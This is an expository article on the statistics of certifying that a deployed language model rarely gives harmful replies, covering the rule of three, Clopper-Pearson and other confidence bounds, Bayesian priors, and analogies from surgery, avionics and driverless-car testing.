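# Certifying that a deployed language model rarely gives harmful replies

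## What is being certified

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same message can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Developers train their models to avoid harmful replies, such as instructions for making a weapon, but training makes these replies rarer, not impossible. Nobody can list every reply and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, because a vocabulary of V tokens and a reply length of L tokens allow on the order of V^L replies to a single prompt (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*).

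A developer can sample some conversations, have a person or another model judge each one, and use the number of harmful ones to infer how common harm is among the conversations that nobody has checked. If the inference follows a procedure with a known chance of error, the result is a certificate. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language model systems, describes the usual method. The tester fixes a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, counts the acceptable responses, and uses the two numbers to compute an interval for the true probability of an acceptable response at a chosen confidence level. Its example requirement is that a response to a harm-eliciting prompt be safe with probability at least 0.99, which allows one failure in a hundred. Another developer might set a limit of one in ten thousand and count conversations rather than single responses.

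### The draw, the distribution and the rate

Each draw is a whole conversation, including the user's messages and the model's replies. The judge labels it Y = 1 if any reply is harmful and Y = 0 otherwise. Five harmful replies count the same as one, and a mild insult counts the same as a working recipe for poison unless the developer instructs the judge to count only more serious harm.

Conversations come from a distribution D, such as all the conversations users have with a service in a given month. Both what users write and the tokens the model samples are random. The harmful-reply rate p is the probability that Y = 1 over both sources of randomness.

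The developer draws n conversations independently, meaning that the label of one gives no information about the label of another once p is known. The number K of harmful ones then follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. Picking conversations at random from the complete log achieves this, near enough. Taking 100 conversations from each of 300 users does not. In the extreme case where each user's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless, those 30,000 labels carry no more information than 300.

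### The certificate in full

Two more numbers are needed. The target rate α is the highest harmful-reply rate that the developer will accept, here 0.0001. The error probability δ is the chance that the procedure certifies a system whose true rate is above the target, here at most 0.05. The full certificate then reads:

> The harmful-reply rate is at most 0.0001 for this version of the model with its current system prompt, filters and sampling settings, when conversations come from distribution D and judge J provides the labels. The certification procedure uses independent draws from D and has at most a 0.05 probability of certifying a system whose rate is above 0.0001.

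Most procedures use an upper confidence bound U, a number computed from the sample that is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever the true rate is. The developer certifies when U ≤ 0.0001. If the true rate is higher than 0.0001, the developer certifies only when U falls below the true rate, which happens in at most 5% of samples. This guarantee does not ensure that good systems pass, since a procedure that never certified anything would have an error probability of zero. How often good systems pass depends mostly on the sample size n.

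The certificate holds only under the exact conditions it states. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for bounding the probability that a model's response breaks a rule, is unusually explicit that its guarantees hold only for the tested weights (the numbers that training has set inside the model), the prompts studied, one sampling setting and a maximum response length. Sampling settings can affect the result. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures (the temperature controls how varied the random choice of tokens is) and found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

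The certificate also depends on the judge and the distribution of prompts. If the judge misses harmful replies, the measured rate will be lower than the true rate, and after launch users may write prompts unlike those in the sample. The developer must also fix the procedure before seeing any labels. Otherwise, they could retest a system whose rate is just above the target on fresh samples until it passes. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system, the chance that it passes within ten attempts is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

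### What the 95% refers to

The certificate's 95% describes how often the procedure would produce a high enough U over repeated samples. Once the developer has drawn one sample and computed U, both U and the true rate are fixed numbers, so U is either at least as high as the true rate or it is not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the name Fundamental Confidence Fallacy to the mistake of reading the 95% as the probability that this model is below its target.

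A simple example uses two observations from a continuous population with an unknown mean. If the first observation is larger, the statistician reports an interval containing all real numbers, and otherwise an empty interval. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure because half of the intervals contain the mean. Yet anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean, so they would not put the chance at 50%. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, also denied that the percentage applies to a particular interval. He regarded using an interval as a decision to behave as if it contained the true value.

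That view suits a release decision rather well, but it doesn't give the probability that a certified model is safe. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 900 have rates just above the target and 100 have rates so far below it that the procedure passes 80 of them. The procedure also passes about 5% of the 900, or 45. Of the 125 certificates issued, 36% are false, even though the procedure's error probability is exactly as stated. If the pool contained no good models, every certificate would be false. Calculating the probability that a certified model is safe therefore requires an assumption about how common safe models were among those submitted. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, makes the same point about intervals in general, that a probability for one particular interval requires a prior distribution.

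Statisticians have not fully agreed on how to interpret a single confidence interval. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) asks what number a person should report if scored on predicting whether one interval covers its target, and notes that writers disagree about whether the 95% still applies to an interval once it has been computed. The dispute matters less for certificates than it may seem. In the pool above, we can expect at least 95% of the 1,000 upper bounds to be at or above the true rate, so 95% is a fair forecast for a bound picked at random. But the bounds that fall below the true rate are concentrated among the 125 that were low enough to certify, which are the only ones a developer would publish.

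Readers of a certificate will probably get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire's methodology, but later surveys in Spain and China also found high error rates. These errors are a good reason to make clear in the certificate itself that the 5% applies to the procedure, as the wording above does.

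### Rate, fixed prompt and worst case

Papers on rare harmful replies measure at least three different quantities, often under similar names. The first is q(x), the probability that the model answers a given prompt x harmfully on a fresh attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk. The second is the harmful-reply rate p, the average of q(x) over the prompts that users send, weighted by how often each occurs. The third is the worst case, the largest q(x) over all prompts that anyone could send.

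A service with only two possible prompts, A and B, and one reply per conversation is enough to show how they differ. Nearly everyone sends A, and one user in 100,000 sends B.

| | Share of conversations | Harm probability, model 1 | Harm probability, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.99999 | 0 | 0.0000099 |
| Prompt B | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.0000099 |
| Rate over the distribution | | 0.0000099 | 0.0000099 |
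| Worst case | | 0.99 | 0.0000099 |

Both models have a rate about a tenth of the target, so both qualify for the certificate. But Model 1 answers prompt B harmfully 99 times in 100. Sampling is unlikely to reveal this, since a sample of 30,000 conversations has only about a 26% chance of containing B. An attacker who knows about B will send only B, so the attacker's prompts no longer follow D and the rate for that attacker is 0.99.

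*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) addressed something close to the worst case. The project defined its goal as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment, so it searched for inputs on which its system failed and trained on them. This made the system more robust to similar attacks but did not remove all failures. Jones and colleagues use an intermediate quantity, the "worst-query risk", which is the largest q(x) among n prompts drawn from a distribution. It never decreases as n grows, and it excludes prompts that the distribution never produces.

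A model can produce harmful replies to many fixed prompts and still have a low overall rate of harmful replies. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful requests to five models, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When the same model answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one. The larger figure counts requests, not replies. A request with a harm probability of only 0.0001 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts, so a model could score high on this count while almost all of its replies were harmless. The requests also come from a benchmark of harmful questions, and the experiment doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary traffic. It does show that one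 harmless reply to a prompt is weak evidence that q(x) is zero.

The direction of a bound also needs checking, because a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but clearing a model takes an upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues compute lower bounds on q(x) for a fixed prompt. In one experiment, they showed that a small Llama model produces a harmful answer to a question about explosives with probability at least 0.0000004, while ordinary sampling with the same computing budget could only place the probability below 0.052. *BEAVER* applies its per-prompt bounds to 300 prompts drawn at random from a distribution of adversarial ones. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test lead each of five models to reveal a leaked email address more than one time in ten. Prompts the tool cannot resolve count as not risky, so the matching upper figure does not limit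 the true share.

### From single replies to conversations and daily traffic

Many measurements count single replies, so a developer has to convert them. Suppose that a conversation has ten replies and that each is harmful with probability 0.00001, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10 ≈ 0.0001,

so a rate of one in 100,000 per reply already uses up a target of one in 10,000 per conversation. Independence is not essential for the upper limit. However the replies depend on one another, the conversation rate cannot exceed the sum of the ten probabilities, which is 0.0001. It can be lower: if harmful replies always come ten at a time in the same conversation, the conversation rate is only 0.00001. Where lengths vary, the reply rate times the average number of replies per conversation gives the same kind of upper limit.

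A weak per-reply guarantee becomes much weaker when converted to cover a whole conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from the naive method of raising a per-turn safety bound to the power of the number of turns, which shrinks a bound of 0.99 to about 0.90 after ten turns. The paper proposes using the structure of conversations to reduce this loss.

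If the judge sees replies one at a time, no formula can account for harm that lies in their combination. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe through a series of turns that each look acceptable, and proposes calling this Conversational Risk Accumulation. A judge that labels each reply separately would find no harmful replies in such a conversation. This is a strong argument for giving the judge the whole conversation and instructing it to label a reply harmful if that reply completes something dangerous that earlier replies began.

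At the target rate of one in ten thousand, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 100 harmful ones every day. Developers already measure rates of about this size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports rates of undesired behaviour from a study of about 1.3 million conversations, using a method that cannot be expected to detect behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

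A developer who wants no harmful conversations at all needs a far lower rate. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. Their footnote treats this average as the probability of at least one harmful output in a day, but that probability is about 63%, because some days have none and others have several. For a 95% chance of no harmful conversations in a day of a million independent ones, the rate would have to be about one in 20 million, or about 1/2,000 of the target.

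## When no harmful reply is found: the rule of three

The easiest certificate to work out is one that the developer issues only if the judge finds no harmful conversations, so that K = 0. The developer can stop judging at the first harmful conversation, and only has to choose n.

### The exact count

Each conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent ones are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. Among the models that should not pass, the likeliest to slip through is therefore one with a rate barely above α, and its chance of a clean sample is no more than (1 − α)^n. To keep the error probability at or below δ, the developer needs

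(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05 the division is 2.99573 / 0.000100005 = 29,955.8, so the developer needs 29,956 conversations. Other targets and confidence levels give these counts:

| Target rate α | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
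| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 690,773 |

The required sample grows slowly with the confidence level. Cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the sample by 2.3, while making the target rate of harmful replies ten times lower multiplies it by ten.

The rule of three comes from two approximations. For small α, −ln(1 − α) is nearly α, and −ln 0.05 is 2.9957, which is nearly 3. The number of conversations needed is therefore about 3/α, and solving for α gives an upper confidence bound of about 3/n after n conversations with no harmful reply. Both approximations are slightly conservative. When α is 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 30,000 conversations instead of 29,956. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

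The rule of three became famous through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, with examples such as a surgeon who has not yet lost a patient. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a short 1981 note by Louis. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in 1995 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommended it for any series of more than 30 patients, and noted that even at 20 patients it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

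### Two ways to misread a clean sample

Observing no harm does not show that the risk is zero. A model with ten times the target rate, one harmful conversation in 1,000, still has a 74% chance of producing 300 clean conversations in a row. Eypasch and colleagues wrote about surgeons who mistook zero observed harm for zero risk. They collected well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gall bladder, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Applying the rule of three to each report gave upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranging from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

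The opposite mistake is to take 3/n as an estimate of the rate. Suppose two teams test the same model, one on 3,000 conversations and the other on 30,000, and neither finds a harmful reply. Their bounds are 0.001 and 0.0001, even though the model's true rate is the same for both. The bound from a sample with no harmful replies depends only on the sample size and the confidence level. Eypasch and colleagues make this point about small surgical series, although their label for 3/n, "maximum risk", is unfortunate because the true risk can be higher.

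Both mistakes distorted a real calculation. A screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had tested about 13,000 newborns, all correctly negative, when Smith's daughter Casey became its first positive. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it depended almost entirely on the test's false-positive rate. If that rate were zero, she would certainly have the disorder. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 instead lowers the probability to below 2%. Winkler and colleagues preferred an estimate of 1/14,000, based on the record and on experts' advice, which gives about 5%. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) got a similar 4.9% by supposing one false positive in 13,000.

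The bound looked cautious and made a sick child seem less likely. A developer who uses 3/n in a later calculation, such as how many staff are needed to review harmful conversations, should likewise treat it as an upper limit, because the actual rate could well be a tenth or a hundredth of it.

### How often a good model fails the test

Engineers who test products distinguish the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad product, from the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. The choice of n above limits only the consumer's risk. For a model with true rate p, the chance of passing is (1 − p)^n, and when n is the minimum count this is very nearly

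δ^(p/α).

A model's chance of passing depends only on the ratio of its true rate of harmful replies to the target rate. A model whose true rate is a tenth of the target passes with probability 0.05^0.1, or about 74%.

| True rate | Passes with 29,956 (95%) | Passes with 46,050 (99%) | Passes with 69,075 (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.00005 | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.00001 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
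| 0.000001 | 97% | 95% | 93% |

A model that gives harmful replies at half the permitted rate fails nearly four times in five. To have a 95% chance of passing the smallest of these tests, a model needs a rate of about one in 584,000, which is about 58 times lower than the target. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is over the limit.

Collecting more conversations under the same rule makes a producer's good model more likely to fail, because each one is another chance for a harmful reply. A model whose rate of harmful conversations is a tenth of the target has only a 37% chance of completing 100,000 conversations with no harmful reply. Larger samples help the producer only if the rule allows a few harmful conversations, which Clopper-Pearson bounds make possible. The zero-failure test needs the fewest conversations of any fixed-size test that counts harmful ones and keeps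 the error probability at 5%, but it rejects more good models than a larger test that allows a few failures.

### Letting a prior shrink the sample

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of p before the test, and updates it with the sample to get a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that this model's p is below the target, which the confidence bound cannot give.

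The usual priors for a rate p are beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1), and observing n clean conversations updates the prior to Beta(a, b + n). Under the uniform prior, a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n clean conversations, the posterior probability that p exceeds α is then (1 − α)^(n+1). This is the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n, so the uniform prior requires exactly one fewer clean conversation to reach the same threshold.

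The Jeffreys prior, a = b = 0.5, is another common default and has more of its weight near 0 and near 1. With this prior and large n, 2np behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, which is below 1.96² ≈ 3.84 with probability 95%. The upper limit on p is therefore about 1.92/n, and the developer needs about 19,200 clean conversations. Changing the prior alone reduces the required sample by more than a third.

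Winkler and colleagues make the best case for accepting savings of this kind. They argue that an analyst should be candid about what is already known instead of trying to be conservative. Both default priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, though nobody believes that a medical procedure or a commercial chatbot does harm that often. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent harmed 15 patients in 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. They chose a prior with a mean equal to the old agent's risk and a 95% chance that the new risk was below five times that level, which lowered the limit to 0.11%. When they varied the prior's strength widely but kept its mean, the limit never rose above 0.4%.

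The same paper contains the main evidence against relying on a default prior. In its contrast-agent example, moving a and b together from 1 towards 0 lowered the upper limit from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior would hardly matter if many events had been observed, but a sample with none provides little information about how the probability is spread among the very low rates, so the prior's shape near zero largely determines the upper limit.

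If we apply the contrast-agent prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), to the running example, about 2,000 clean conversations would be enough for a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below 0.0001. But under this prior, that probability is already about 80% before we sample any conversations, even though the prior's mean is 15 times the target, so the test only has to raise it from 80% to 95%. A model with a rate exactly at the target would produce no harmful replies in 2,000 conversations 82% of the time, and so pass.

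The Jeffreys prior starts with far less of its probability below the target, only 0.6%. It still doesn't meet the certificate's guarantee, because a model just above the target passes a test of 19,200 conversations about 15% of the time, and the certificate permits only 5%. In the earlier pool of 900 models just above the target and 100 good ones, the shorter test would pass about 132 of the bad models and 87 of the good ones, raising the share of false certificates from 36% to 60%.

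With a prior that matched this pool, a developer would need a longer test, about 56,000 conversations with no harmful reply, to be 95% sure that a model drawn from the pool is one of the good ones. An honest prior can lengthen the test as well as shorten it, so a developer who uses one only when it shortens the test is not being candid.

A developer might look for a trustworthy prior in a record of safe models built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if a method has succeeded n times out of n and we start from ignorance about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models in a row, the probability that the sixth is good is therefore 6/7, or 86%. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in the relevant ways, and they knew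 of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Expert analysis is another possible source, but it also has a poor record. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that costly analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation are "so often wrong".

The Bayesian calculation is still valid, but for a different question. A developer can publish its result next to the certificate and state the prior, so that a sceptic can substitute another. The certificate still requires 29,956 conversations whatever the prior, because that number limits the error for every rate above the target, including rates the developer considers unlikely.

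### What testing alone could show for software and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied the same binomial model to aircraft control programs. They took a typical requirement to be a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them on such a flight, so it may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10^15. If a system only just met the requirement, it would take about 10 billion hours to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They concluded that testing cannot establish reliability at this level, and that the industry had to choose between weakening its requirements and giving up on measurement, though they liked neither option.

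Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods. For an observer with a particular kind of prior ignorance, t hours without failure give only a 50% chance of another t hours without failure. A uniform prior on p gives the same result for conversations. After 29,956 clean ones, the chance that the next 29,956 are also clean is about a half. A strong prior belief does not solve the problem. Even in the mildest case they examined, an observer had to start out believing that a program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the chance was 50%.

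Both papers also examined alternatives to the count that a chatbot developer might try. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with the records of six test programs and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to discover the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the aircraft requirement. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that only a long fresh run without failure can rule this out. A developer who retrains a language model after finding a harmful reply therefore has to start the count again.

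Another way to reduce the number of trials is to test two safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates, but this assumes that they fail independently. Suppose that a model writes something harmful in at most one conversation in 100, and that a separate filter misses at most one harmful conversation in 100. Under that assumption, harm gets through in at most one conversation in 10,000, and each safeguard seems to need only 299 trials without a failure. Software engineers hoped for a similar benefit from having separate teams write versions of the same program, with a vote to outweigh any one version's mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than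 others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by the next more likely. A cleverly disguised request could defeat a model and its filter for the same reason, so the developer should test the two together.

The zero-failure formula reached a wider public through *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so the same calculation for them gives 3.9 million miles, or two months for the same fleet.

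Kalra and Paddock stressed that these figures are minimums, since real cars will have accidents. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries. Developers would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and regulators would need rules that could change as evidence came in. Even then, they expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

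A fleet of 100 cars is tiny, and a larger one would cover the distance sooner. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the resulting centuries of driving silly and calculates that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about five months. But a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is hard to distinguish from a launch, and Kalra and Paddock wanted evidence before one. Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident, but conceded that the calculation assumes the car and its driving conditions don't change, which is normally false.

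The objection about fleet size mostly succeeds for chatbots. A developer can generate thousands of conversations in parallel without exposing anyone to harm, and 29,956 is small compared with the roughly 1.3 million in OpenAI's study. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, noting that a system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing even at aircraft standards. A target of one in ten thousand is also much less strict than those standards. A flight computer with that failure rate per input, at ten inputs a second, would fail about every 17 minutes. British nuclear guidelines of the time, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and the industry relied on separate safety mechanisms for any reliability beyond that.

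This advantage soon runs out as targets get stricter. Showing a rate of one in 20 million, which is needed for a 95% chance of a day without harm, takes about 60 million judged conversations with no harmful reply. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their earlier argument had set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on how much failure-free testing someone can carry out. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to the equipment that runs the tests and to whatever decides if each output is correct (for a chatbot, the judge).

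## When some harmful replies are found: Clopper-Pearson bounds

A sample with even one harmful conversation fails the zero-failure test, no matter how many clean ones it contains. This wastes evidence, because if the judge finds one harmful conversation in 60,000, the sample still supports a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The usual way to show this is with a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It works for any number of harmful conversations and gives the rule of three when there are none.

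### Building the bound from a test

Suppose the judge finds one harmful conversation in 29,956. For any candidate rate, the developer can calculate the chance of finding one or none. If the true rate were 0.0001, that chance would be 20%, so the sample gives little reason to rule that rate out. At 0.0002, the chance would be only 1.7%. It is 5% at about 0.000158, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. The bound excludes higher rates because the chance of a count this low would be less than 5%.

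In general, after k harmful conversations in n, the bound U is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer equals δ:

Σ C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = δ, summing over i = 0, 1, …, k.

The left side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as U rises from 0 to 1, so there is exactly one solution whenever k is less than n. U falls below the true rate only when the count is so low that the chance of a count no higher is less than δ. Such low counts occur with probability less than δ, so U is at least the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ.

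There is a shortcut to the solution. Imagine that each conversation gets a random number between 0 and 1, and is harmful if its number is below p. Then k or fewer conversations are harmful exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p. That number follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which gives

U = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives the same formula by calculus and gives it in the statistics language R as qbeta(0.95, k + 1, n − k). For 12 events in 1,600 trials, the observed share is 0.0075 and the bound is 0.0121. When k = 0, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is the rule of three.

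In *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, Quigley and Revie (2011) object to methods that analysts use only after observing zero events, because choosing a method based on the data makes the benefits of the whole procedure hard to assess. Committing to the Clopper-Pearson bound in advance also avoids this problem, since the same formula applies to every count, including zero.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

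Clopper and Pearson's method also gives a lower limit, and a 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The interval's upper end therefore solves the equation above with 0.025 in place of 0.05. If the sample contains no harmful replies, the developer needs ln 0.025 / ln(1 − 0.0001), or about 36,900 conversations, instead of 29,956.

The extra 23% adds nothing that the certificate uses. Scholz advises anyone mainly concerned with a small risk to use the upper bound alone. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, add that the lower limit is zero when the sample contains no harmful replies. A lower limit of zero cannot be too high, so the interval can only be wrong at its upper end, and the nominal 95% interval is really a 97.5% upper bound.

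A developer who takes an upper limit from a paper or a software package should check whether it is one-sided or two-sided. Nazeri and colleagues compute two-sided 99% intervals for a fixed prompt, so when they find no harmful reply their upper limit has 99.5% confidence. The developer should also choose which kind to report before seeing the count. Suppose someone reports the one-sided 95% bound if a sample of 29,956 conversations contains no harmful replies, and the two-sided 95% interval otherwise. If the true rate is just above the target, the reported range excludes the true rate about 6% of the time, because the one-sided bound falls below it 5% of the time and the lower limit of the two-sided interval is sometimes above it.

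### How many conversations each failure costs

The table below shows how many harmful conversations the developer can allow for a target of 0.0001 at 95% confidence. The last three columns give the chance that a model passes if its true rate is half, a fifth or a tenth of the target.

| Harmful conversations allowed | Conversations needed | Passes at 1/2 of target | Passes at 1/5 | Passes at 1/10 |
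|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Allowing one failure adds about 17,400 conversations to the required sample, and allowing a second adds about 15,500 more. Each further failure adds fewer, with the increase approaching 10,000, the number of conversations in which a model at the target rate produces one harmful conversation on average.

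To plan a test, the developer needs a guess at the model's true rate. Suppose earlier checks suggest a rate of about 0.00002, a fifth of the target, and the developer wants at least a 90% chance of passing if that guess is right. Allowing two harmful conversations gives an 87% chance, and allowing three gives 93%. The developer therefore plans to draw about 77,500 conversations and certify the model if at most three are harmful. A model at the target rate would produce 7.75 harmful conversations on average and pass 5% of the time, while a model at the guessed rate would produce 1.55 on average.

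If the guess is wrong, the error probability is still 5%, but a model that meets the target may fail the test. Under this plan, a model with half the target rate would pass only 46% of the time. To give that model a 90% chance of passing, the developer would have to test about 255,000 conversations and allow up to 17 harmful replies. A model at three quarters of the target rate would need about 1.2 million conversations, with about 102 harmful replies allowed. Lowering the true rate before the test, through better training or filtering, can reduce the judging needed far more than any refinement of the statistics.

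Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows how reasonably good systems can fail certification when the sample is small. The paper tests eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model outputs a confidence level with its answer, and the question goes to a person if that confidence is below a threshold. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, computed from 200 questions, certifies the error rate among the answers that are not passed to a person. Out of 22 pairs of model and question set, three met a limit of 20% and none met a limit of 10%.

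One of the three had an error rate of 8.1% on fresh questions. But a 10% limit allows at most 12 errors in 200 questions, and a model with a true error rate of 8.1% would make that few only about 17% of the time. Shen's procedure was even stricter because it corrected for trying many thresholds.

### Why Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds need more

Papers on machine learning often use bounds that apply to any quantity between 0 and 1, not only to yes-or-no labels. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. Its one-sided form gives the upper bound

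U = K/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If the sample contains no harmful replies, the first term of the Hoeffding bound is zero, and the second falls to α when n = ln(1/δ) / (2α²). With the running numbers, this is about 150 million conversations, 5,000 times as many as the exact bound requires. Making the target ten times stricter multiplies the Hoeffding sample size by 100 but the exact sample size by only ten.

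The formula requires so many conversations because its second term ignores how much the labels vary. It has to hold even for a label that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which has a variance of 0.25. A harm label with a rate of 0.0001 has a variance of about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) points out that Hoeffding's paper also derives a sharper bound, based on the yes-or-no case. For a sample with no harmful replies, that bound reduces to (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which again gives 29,956 conversations. With one harmful reply, it requires about 57,400, compared with 47,400 for Clopper-Pearson.

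Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the sample. In the version by Maurer and Pontil, the upper bound is the observed share, plus a term that depends on the sample variance, plus

7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

With no harmful conversations, the first two parts are zero, but this remainder does not fall to 0.0001 until n is about 86,000. Some remainder is necessary because a sample that misses rare harm also has zero variance. The remainder is this large because the proof has to cover every distribution of values between 0 and 1 and also allow for error in the estimated variance. The bound is therefore roughly 8.6/n instead of 3/n.

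A developer with yes-or-no labels doesn't need this generality. It becomes useful if the judge grades each conversation on a scale, say 0.2 for an insult and 1 for a recipe for poison, because the binomial formula doesn't apply to such scores.

### How the normal approximation fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks treats the observed share as normally distributed. For a one-sided 95% bound it gives

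U = K/n + 1.645 · √((K/n)(1 − K/n) / n).

With K = 0 this bound is zero, whatever the sample size, so even ten conversations with no harmful replies would appear to show that the model never gives one. Scholz shows that the bound's minimum coverage is zero, where coverage is the chance that the bound is at least as high as the true rate, and the minimum is taken over all true rates. When the true rate is positive but close enough to zero, nearly every sample contains no harmful replies and gives a bound of zero, which is too low.

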